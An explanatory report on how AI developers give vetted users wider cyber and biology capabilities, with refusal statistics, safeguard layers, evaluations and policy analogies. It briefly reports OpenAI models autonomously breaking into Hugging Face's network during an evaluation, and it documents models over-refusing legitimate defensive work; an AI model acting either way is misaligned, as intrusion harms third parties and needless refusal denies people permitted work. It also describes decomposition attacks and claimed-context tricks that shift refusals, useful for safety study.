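# How AI developers decide which capabilities to give trusted and untrusted users

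## Why one model gives different users different answers

Companies that build large AI models let some users do more with them than others. Some abilities can be used both to protect and to harm. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software can help the owner fix them or help an intruder get in. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore check who certain users are and what they work on, and allow them tasks that are withheld from everyone else. Governments have begun to take part in these decisions. The practice is most developed in cybersecurity, and biology is the other main case.

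OpenAI's May 2026 post *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* illustrates the practice with a flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-55182 in a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. In the example, a user asks for a proof of concept, which is a small working demonstration that the flaw is real, and for the exploit, the code that takes advantage of it.

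GPT-5.5 with its default settings declines to provide the exploit. The user sees either a short refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions, or a notice that OpenAI's systems have flagged the chat, with an invitation to apply for Trusted Access for Cyber, the company's programme for vetted security workers. A user whom OpenAI has approved for the programme sends the same prompt and gets the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and written instructions. When the approved user then asks GPT-5.5 to run the exploit against a live website and make that machine identify its operating system, it declines and offers to help check systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stricter checks, builds the tool for attacking the live site. The site is a placeholder address, and GPT-5.5-Cyber's reported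 success was on a local test server, so the example doesn't show a break-in at a real website.

Users get different answers because they have different access tiers, not because the model is more skilled for some of them. An access tier determines which restricted tasks a user may have the model do. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, which makes it a permissive model, and did not intend it to be much more capable. A verified user is a person or organisation that the developer has checked and approved for some restricted tasks. OpenAI has since rearranged its tiers, and Anthropic has three of its own, but both still sort users this way.

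Unverified users face safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the post that launched the programme in February, describes two layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse tasks such as stealing passwords. It also runs safety classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block or reroute those they rate as risky. Removing one layer can leave the other in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later general model, completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% for approved users whose requests skip the outer filters, so nearly all the refusals without those filters came from the model's training.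 GPT-5.6-Cyber, the permissive version, completed 95.0%.

### The same words from defenders and attackers

An ability is dual-use if it can serve both protective and harmful ends. The exploit in OpenAI's example is dual-use because a website's owner can run it to check whether a repair worked, but a criminal can also run it to break in. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this overlap as the reason the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work.

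Defenders and attackers often type the same thing, so reading a request more closely may not show which of them sent it. In its February post, OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or from someone who plans to break into a system that runs it. The word "my" doesn't distinguish them, since an intruder with a stolen copy can type it too. Requests from people who respond to attacks are even harder to tell apart from attackers' requests, because these people handle attackers' tools and their questions are full of the same terms.

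*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a biology question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher has good reason to ask this, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. An attacker can also break a question that any model would refuse into a series of ordinary ones, which Wybitul discusses as a decomposition attack. A filter that checks messages one at a time would miss this because each message is ordinary.

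The text of a request gives some information about how dangerous the answer would be. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) sets three tasks for each of 430 software vulnerabilities: explain the flaw, write a proof of concept, and write an exploit. Security experts rated every proof of concept on a four-level scale according to how much work would remain before someone could attack with it. The researchers then gave some of the proofs of concept to two AI models and asked for finished exploits. With those at the top of the scale, which needed the least further work, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks, and the other's from 21 to 26. Some proofs of concept are therefore close to a working attack, while others only make a program crash.

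Even this is hard to judge. Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed on whether a demonstration was lower or higher risk in 82.4% of comparisons. The scale also rates the answer without considering who asked for it, so a finished exploit gets a top score even when it is routine work for a tester the target has hired.

### Serving everyone, refusing everyone, telling users apart

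A developer that cannot tell defenders from attackers by what they write can serve everyone, refuse everyone, or find out more about its users and treat them differently.

If a model helps everyone, both defenders and attackers get all the help it can offer without filling in any forms. Unskilled attackers probably gain the most. Saebo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that engineers with no security background obtained working exploits overnight from Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company held back from general release.

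In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, Anthropic tells them never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and to weigh how likely harm is given the plausible reasons behind a request. In cybersecurity, however, the leading companies' products come close to a blanket refusal for anything beyond explanation. Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models (models whose parameters the developer keeps private). Five refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including the 157 proofs of concept that the experts had rated as lower-risk. Another, Claude Opus 4.8, refused 93.0% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones, when it should have refused the higher-risk ones more often.

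The researchers score each model by adding the share of safe requests it accepts to the share of risky requests it refuses, then subtracting one. Perfect sorting scores 1, and refusing everything scores 0. A flat rule of "explain flaws, refuse the rest" would score 0.733, and no model matched it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, at 0.724. Almost all the refusals (99.5%) came from the companies' filters rather than the models. This does not contradict OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, because when a filter blocks a request first, researchers cannot see how the model would have responded.

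Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, encountered such refusals in July 2026, after an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of its network and left a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff first gave the log to leading models hosted by other companies, but the safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face did not yet know what had driven the attack when it published its account. Fortune (2026) later identified the attackers as OpenAI models, which, according to Saebo and colleagues, had acted on their own initiative during a cybersecurity evaluation.

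Any limits on the attacking models did not prevent the intrusion, while the limits on hosted models delayed the investigation. Hugging Face worked around this by running a large model itself, but a smaller victim might not have had the engineers or hardware to do so. The company added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have also met high refusal rates across the leading models.

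The remaining option is to tell users apart. Wybitul argues that when a model would otherwise refuse a request, verification can only help honest users, because they can either accept the refusal or prove their credentials and get an answer. He adds that verification need not reduce safety if the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. His paper is a proposal and does not test whether real checks are that strict.

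Requiring verification for questions that models now answer freely would take away access that honest users already have. Using data on how people use Anthropic's models, Wybitul estimates an upper limit on this loss for biology. If every question about pathogens required verification, about 0.85% of all queries would be affected, while existing filters wrongly refuse around 0.5%. Although the overall share is small, the burden would fall heavily on biologists.

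Distinguishing between users creates problems that refusal rates do not measure. The developer holds records that link real names to sensitive questions. Researchers in countries that do not issue the required certificates may be unable to get access. Selective access, through OpenAI's programme or Anthropic's Project Glasswing for organisations that secure critical software, also lets AI companies influence which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this a new power center in the industry.

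### Hosted models and downloaded models

Every version of this approach requires the developer to control what passes between the user and the model. This is possible with a hosted model because it runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls. Each request comes from an account, so the developer can apply the safeguards for that account's tier and can revise that decision later.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without the developer's controls. The developer cannot see who is using the model or what they request, and a user with some technical skill can retrain it to refuse less. The developer can decide whether to publish the parameters, but it cannot make that decision separately for each user or recall the copies.

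Saebo and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 1,290 tasks each. GLM 5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten. The models succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check automatically, so they were capable as well as willing. All ten of MiMo's refusals came from a filter run by the company hosting it for the test. Someone running MiMo on their own hardware would have avoided that filter, and the same freedom let Hugging Face's staff finish their investigation.

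### Identity, intent and authorisation

Deciding whether a user is trustworthy means answering several separate questions: who the user is, what they intend to do, and, though this is easy to overlook, whether whoever controls the target system has agreed to it.

A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report weaknesses, may have a confirmed identity and good intentions, but she is still breaking in if she tests a bank that never hired her. An employee may have her employer's written permission to probe its network and still plan to sell what she finds. A student who attacks a practice server on his own laptop needs no one else's permission, though the AI developer may not know who he is.

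The evidence available for identity, authorisation and intent also differs. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, asks individuals for a government photo ID and organisations for details such as a business registration number. Those documents establish identity. For authorisation, a company's in-house attack team must confirm when it applies that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation covers the team's general practice, not any particular target. Anthropic prohibits requests with stated malicious intent in every tier, but when a user doesn't state such intent, a developer has to infer it from the request and from what the user does over time.

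Many users say who they are and why they are asking, but these statements are weak evidence because anyone can make them up. Saebo and colleagues added a line of context to 50 of their tasks, presenting the sender as a student, a company's security engineer, a hired tester or a researcher measuring AI models. Three of the five models they tested hardly changed their behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 53.4% of safe requests without the extra line and between 37.0% and 50.7% with it, depending on the line added. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of risky requests without the extra line and as few as 20.8% with it.

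An older generation of models was more likely to refuse requests that mentioned authorisation. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how models from 2024 responded to 2,390 legitimate requests from a student competition in defending computer networks. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. Requests that mentioned authorisation involved harder tasks, but this alone does not explain the gap, because deleting the mention from the same requests reduced refusals to 13.7%. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that the models had learned to treat the claim as a warning sign because attackers so often pose as authorised testers.

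OpenAI's example depends on the same distinctions. A user needs nobody else's permission to write the exploit and test it on a server built for that purpose, so OpenAI can base most of its decision on a check of the user. That check doesn't stop the user from copying the file and using it on another target, however. Whether to help run the exploit against a live site also depends on whose site it is, which neither an approved account nor the address in the prompt establishes.

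## Estimating what a restriction gains and what it costs

A restriction does good when it keeps a capability from attackers who could not get it elsewhere, and harm when it keeps that capability from defenders who would have used it. To weigh the two, a developer has to estimate how much the model adds to what attackers can already do, how much it helps defenders, how soon attackers will have an equal tool from another source, and how fast defenders can repair the flaws they find.

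All four are comparisons with what would happen anyway, so a model's raw scores are not enough to determine them. A model that can break into a company's network gives little extra help to a criminal who already has another model that can do so. Similarly, a long list of newly found flaws does little for a company that has nobody free to fix them.

### What the model adds for attackers

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how well they can attack simulated company networks. Each model gets a goal and has to reach it without human help. The designers planted a weak route for models to find in the earlier networks, but not in Zero Energy, the hardest network so far, which imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research.

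*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

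The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful for judging a restriction than the perfect score. An attacker with only that July model would have failed under these conditions, so the difference is roughly what the newer models add. Other tests show a smaller difference. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

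The institute switched off the models' safeguards for cybersecurity. Its results therefore don't describe what an unverified user gets, but they are the right measurement for this purpose, because they show what the safeguards hold back. Several other features of the test make it hard to apply to real companies, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) goes through them:

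- Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test gives no evidence on whether the models could avoid detection.
- The network is smaller than most corporate ones and has no cloud systems or real users. An attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search through.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would, so the runs did not test breaking in from outside.

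The institute still considers the result a minimum, because passing one test does not show the most a model can do. It also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

Attacks on real organisations currently depend on weaker tools. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses using cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. AI made the attacks faster and cheaper but did not give the attackers abilities that a typical attacker lacked. A restriction on the best hosted models would not have stopped attacks run on open-weight models. It could only prevent more advanced attacks like those seen in Zero Energy, and nobody has measured how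 many criminals would attempt these if they could.

### How long approved defenders stay ahead

The head start is the time during which approved defenders have a capability that attackers lack. Nobody can observe it directly, because attackers do not announce what they use. Developers cannot keep open-weight models from attackers, so researchers instead measure how far these models trail closed ones. They take the best open-weight model, find the closed model with about the same score, and count the months between the two releases.

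Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, compared open-weight and closed models for the research group Epoch AI in October. The best open-weight model on their cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, had estimated a slightly shorter lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The institute gives the network result less weight because it had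 fewer networks than short tasks. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, likewise found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity.

These figures describe past releases, and in July the AI Security Institute warned that they did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. The institute's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), provides partial evidence on this question. It tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in November, on three new networks. The model did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, and the institute concluded that the gap had broadly held.

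The head start may be shorter than this lag, because an attacker can steal an approved user's account or buy access from a reseller, and a state can train its own model. A rival company may also release an equally capable closed model with weaker safeguards. The head start may also be longer, because attackers do not all adopt a new model on the day it appears. Price is unlikely to delay them much. The institute estimated in July that a long attack run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Opus model.

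### What defenders find and what they repair

The most detailed figures on defenders come from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison comes close to measuring what the restricted model adds for a defender, although the two models were used on different versions of the code.

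In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details needed to check. If he is right, the restriction does little to harm excluded defenders or hinder attackers, because both can use other models.

Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. The public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains follows flaws that its models, including Mythos Preview, have found in open-source software, meaning software whose code anyone can read and reuse. It leaves out what the partners found in their own code. On November 2, 2026 the counts were:

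| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Some reports skipped a stage. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every crash or suspected weakness as a candidate, even before anyone has examined it. The share of flaws fixed therefore depends heavily on which total is used. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck calculated that maintainers had fixed 0.8% of all findings. By November that share was 1.7%, but maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

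Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, some patches had probably gone uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded, with some asking the company to slow down. The 90-day period no longer explains much. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 flaws disclosed and 97 patched as of May 22. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

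The two sets of figures also give a rough repair rate. Anthropic counted 532 new patches between the two dates, or about 100 a month, while the backlog of disclosed but unpatched flaws grew from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers were therefore repairing about 3% of the backlog a month, taking the midpoint of those two figures as its size.

Companies that own the code they are checking can fix vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these firms fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. How much a restriction hinders defense therefore depends on which defenders it excludes. Wider access to a tool for finding flaws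 does little for overloaded volunteers, but it may lead to many more repairs at companies with their own engineers.

Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre is less optimistic about defenders generally. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his view that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If so, defenders would gain less than attackers from equal access.

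### A worked example in flaw-months

The following example uses round numbers to show how the estimates combine. The numbers do not describe any real model.

Suppose a piece of software has 1,000 flaws and the developer looks 12 months ahead. A flaw-month is one flaw that is still unfixed at the start of a month in which attackers have the tool. Fewer flaw-months are better.

Under open release, everyone gets the tool immediately, and defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. Under a six-month restriction, only approved defenders have the tool at first, and they fix 10% a month. The developer then releases it to everyone, and the rate rises to 20%. The table gives the number of unfixed flaws at the start of each month, rounded to whole numbers.

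| Month | Open release | Six-month restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 900 |
| 3 | 640 | 810 |
| 4 | 512 | 729 |
| 5 | 410 | 656 |
| 6 | 328 | 590 |
| 7 | 262 | 531 |
| 8 | 210 | 425 |
| 9 | 168 | 340 |
| 10 | 134 | 272 |
| 11 | 107 | 218 |
| 12 | 86 | 174 |
| Total, months 1–6 | 3,689 | 4,686 |
| Total, months 7–12 | 967 | 1,961 |
| Total, all months | 4,656 | 6,646 |

Open release gives attackers the tool from the start, so all 12 months count and the total is 4,656 flaw-months. Under the restriction, the total depends on when attackers get an equal tool. If they lack one until the six months are over, only the second half of the year counts and the total is 1,961. If they had one all along, every month counts and the total is 6,646, which is higher than under open release because the restriction slowed defenders without hindering attackers.

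The developer does not know which of these is true. Let *p* be the chance that attackers already have an equal tool. The expected result of the restriction is then

1,961 + 4,686 × *p*

because the first six months add their 4,686 flaw-months only if attackers have the tool. This equals the 4,656 of open release when *p* = (4,656 − 1,961) ÷ 4,686, or about 0.58. The restriction is the better choice if the chance is below about 58%, and open release is better if it is higher.

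The threshold depends heavily on how fast approved defenders fix flaws. If they fix only 5% a month during the restriction, the two possible results become 2,712 and 8,010 flaw-months, and the threshold falls to about 37%. If they fix 15% a month, it rises to about 79%. A developer can therefore make a restriction easier to justify by approving more people who fix flaws, as long as the larger group does not leak the tool.

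Attackers might also get the tool partway through. With the original repair rates, the restriction results in 4,746 flaw-months if they get it after two months, which is slightly worse than open release, and 3,936 if they get it after three. Defenders therefore need a head start of a little over two months for the restriction to be worthwhile. The measured lag of open-weight models is longer than that, so in this example the danger is that attackers get the tool by faster routes, such as stolen accounts and rival models.

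### What the example leaves out

The 12-month limit favours the restriction. When the count stops, 139 flaws remain unfixed after a restriction and 69 after open release, and the example leaves out whatever attackers do with them later. If the count continued until every flaw was fixed, the threshold would equal the restricted repair rate divided by the open one, which is 10% ÷ 20%, or 50%.

The limit has a larger effect when repairs are slow. With rates of 3% and 6%, closer to the pace on Anthropic's dashboard, the 12-month threshold is about 80%, although the ratio of the rates is still one half. Even under open release, nearly half the flaws would remain unfixed after a year. A developer using these figures would need to decide how far ahead to look before relying on the result.

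The example also treats a flaw as harmless once someone has fixed it. But a fix protects users only after they install it, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with Firefox. They gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working exploits for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Fixing flaws faster may therefore briefly increase the danger unless users also get the updates faster.

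The example counts every flaw equally, although a flaw in a widely used encryption library matters far more than one in an obscure program. Assuming that defenders fix a constant percentage of flaws is also optimistic, because they may fix the easy ones first and then slow down. Programmers also add new flaws, and attackers may need only one. Flaw-months also don't measure damage. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Martin reported that software makers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

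Open release in the example means release without safeguards. Developers can also release a hosted model to everyone with filters on its riskiest uses, which would slow both sides by amounts the example doesn't include. The arithmetic works less well for biology than for software, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than writing a patch, and a single successful attack could outweigh everything else in the sum.

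### The degraded GPS signal

The US government placed a restriction of this kind on GPS from 1990 to 2000, giving trusted users more accurate positions than untrusted ones. Under a policy called Selective Availability, it added errors to the civilian signal, mainly by making the satellites' clocks appear to drift, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. Military receivers held cryptographic keys that let them remove the errors.

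The policy was meant to deny precise positions to hostile forces, which made sense only while they had no other way to get them. Engineers soon found another way, called differential GPS. A receiver at a known location compares its true position with its GPS position and broadcasts the correction to receivers nearby, which cancels most of the deliberate error along with natural errors. By the mid-1990s, the US Coast Guard was itself broadcasting these corrections to ships.

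The restriction had also caused trouble for trusted users who had not yet received the equipment that gave them full access. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the US military did not have enough of its own receivers, and many soldiers carried civilian ones. The government switched off the added error so that they could navigate properly.

In *The Global Positioning System: A Shared National Asset* (1995), the US National Research Council recommended setting the error to zero immediately. President Clinton did so on May 1, 2000. In a statement that day, he said that civilians would get up to ten times better accuracy and that, according to threat assessments, the effect on national security would be minimal. He added that the military could now deny GPS signals within a chosen region. In government measurements at one station, 95% of positions fell within 45 metres of the true location before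 the change and within 6.3 metres after it.

This history supports the worked example's reasoning that once opponents have a substitute, a restriction mainly burdens everyone else. But the example assumes that the restriction ends on schedule after six months, whereas Selective Availability continued for five years after the National Research Council had advised ending it.

### Export-grade encryption

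In the 1990s, US rules limited the strength of the encryption that American companies could sell abroad. Exported software typically used 40-bit keys to scramble messages and 512-bit public keys to set up a connection. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined eavesdropper to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez recovered a 40-bit key from a protected web session in eight days, using computers at research institutes.

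The rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where strong encryption was legal. Companies preferred to sell one product everywhere, and the National Research Council found in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that the controls had reduced the supply of strong products at home. Netscape made a stronger version of its web browser for Americans, but they had to confirm that they were eligible before downloading it, and many used the weaker international version instead. Meanwhile, foreign companies, which the US rules did not bind, could sell strong encryption to anyone.

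The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, but the weak settings stayed in much of the world's software so that older programs could still connect. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes the consequence, an attack called Logjam. An attacker between a browser and a website alters the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. A site that still supports this replies with a weak 512-bit setting. The browser accepts it because nothing in the reply marks it as export-grade, and the attacker can then work out the key.

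After a week of computing to prepare for one commonly used setting, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Because many sites shared that setting, the same week of computing exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular websites that offered encryption. Fifteen years after the policy had ended, American users of those sites were as exposed as foreign ones.

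An estimate that covered only the first 12 months would have missed this harm. The comparison with AI is limited because export rules put a weakness into the products themselves, whereas a hosted model that refuses a request adds no flaw to the user's software. The refusal can only leave existing flaws in place for longer, and the developer can reverse it for everyone at once, as the government did with GPS.

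## Choosing how widely to release a capability

After estimating the benefits and drawbacks of a restriction, a developer still has to decide how many people should get the capability, and which ones. In May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, published a framework for making this decision in cybersecurity. The framework uses the term "differential access" to mean shaping who can use advanced AI so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

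The institute complained that developers often looked only at what criminals might do with a capability, without asking which defenders could use it safely. If a developer denies everyone the capability, attackers may still steal the model or use an open-weight one, while defenders have nothing comparable. The institute calls this an "offensive overhang".

### Six steps and three approaches

The framework takes a developer through six steps:

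1. Assess what the model can do for attackers and for defenders, including what it could do after other companies build on it.
2. Set a specific goal. Reducing flaws in open-source software is too broad to identify the right defenders. Catching flaws while programmers are still writing the code points to those programmers and the platforms they use.
3. Assess the defenders who could serve that goal, and select some of them.
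4. Choose how open to be.
5. Plan the partnerships, policies and support that the choice requires.
6. Build the technical controls, such as identity checks, filters and monitoring.

For the first step, the institute recommends scoring a model's skill from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. The model's highest score in any area becomes its overall score, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another counts as a 5. The institute uses skill as a stand-in for risk, which is harder to measure because it also depends on attackers' motives, their costs and the damage they could do. It acknowledges that without detailed work on those factors, a developer will struggle to justify any particular level of restriction.

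In the fourth step, the developer chooses among three approaches. One, *promote access*, is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer may publish the model's parameters, pay for defenders' use or give defenders early access. Promoting access also makes sense when open-weight models are already as good, because attackers could use those models even if the developer restricted its own.

Under *manage access*, the developer gives stronger capabilities to users it has checked. In the institute's example, a major operating-system maker could have the model automate an entire attack. A vetted researcher could get a proof of concept but no detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else would still face the ordinary safeguards.

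*Deny by default* is for capabilities such as those that would let poorly funded hackers attack as effectively as a state. Only a few defenders get access, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do. Even then, the institute wants developers to look for ways to help defenders. A developer can also combine the approaches, using different ones for different defenders.

### Which defenders come first

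The institute sorts defenders by criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much other people depend on the organisation, either for essential services or for the security of their own systems. Maturity is how well the organisation protects itself and how ready it is to use AI tools.

It uses the term "keystone defenders" for organisations that rank high on both. One of its examples is Microsoft, whose Windows operating system runs on most of the world's desktop computers. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as many energy companies, matter as much but lack the staff or expertise to adopt the tools. "Force multipliers", such as independent security researchers, are less critical but can find flaws in software that many others use. The institute would serve the first two groups before the force multipliers.

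This ranking conflicts with another of its recommendations, to give advanced capabilities only to organisations that meet a basic security standard. A water company could rank near the top but fail the standard. Much of the institute's answer is to give the capability to the security firms that already protect such companies and let them build something the companies can use.

That is the first of four example schemes, each designed for a particular problem:

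| Scheme | Approach | Who gets access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote access | Many security vendors and startups | Build protective tools for operators such as energy companies |
| B. Authorisation for security researchers | Manage access | Many vetted researchers and academics | Find flaws and write exploits, especially for open-source software |
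| C. Rapid response force | Manage access | A smaller group of keystone defenders | Find and fix flaws in their own products |
| D. Attack testing as a service | Deny by default | Very few directly; others receive the findings | Imitate an attack by a state and report the weaknesses |

Scheme D lets defenders benefit from a model without using it themselves, but they have to give whoever runs it access to sensitive systems. If an intelligence agency runs the model, defenders may worry that the agency will hide the flaws it finds so it can use them in its own attacks.

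### Anthropic's small group

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it gave access to the project's eleven launch partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

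In the model's system card, the document that reports its tests, Anthropic says it held the model back because of the large increase in capability. In the launch announcement, Anthropic adds that it expected other developers, including some who might not be careful, to reach the same level before long, and it wanted the makers of the most widely used software to fix their products before then. It also still needed safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less risky model and hoped eventually to offer models of this class to all its users.

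In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) connect the project to scheme C, which they described in the 2025 framework. They had suggested Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples of the members such a group would need, and all three became partners.

Anthropic soon wanted a larger group. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) reports that the White House opposed a plan to expand from roughly 50 organisations to 120, citing misuse and a shortage of computing power. On June 2, after further work with the government, Anthropic announced about 150 new members, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new members are based in more than 15 countries and include organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements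 before getting access.

Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is close to the institute's idea of criticality, and the security requirements are a test of maturity. Anthropic did not think 200 organisations would be enough. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

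### OpenAI's larger programme

A week after Anthropic launched Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a permissive version of GPT-5.4 that could, for example, examine a finished program for weaknesses without its source code. This model was for the programme's highest tiers, and OpenAI started with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The Next Web describes OpenAI as offering the model to thousands of people, but OpenAI gave that number for the whole programme.

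OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for a broad programme. Existing models help attackers, and better tools and more computing time can make those models more capable, so OpenAI saw no sense in waiting for one dangerous model before acting. It also argued that risk depends on the model, who uses it and how. It rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it could increasingly automate.

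Later that month, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out a wider plan for what it calls "controlled acceleration". The plan has five parts: giving trusted defenders access, coordinating with governments and other companies, protecting the models from theft, monitoring their use, and helping ordinary people protect themselves. The paper argues against both unrestricted release and release to only a very small group of partners, on the grounds that criminals can do real harm with mid-level models and will not wait for defenders to catch up.

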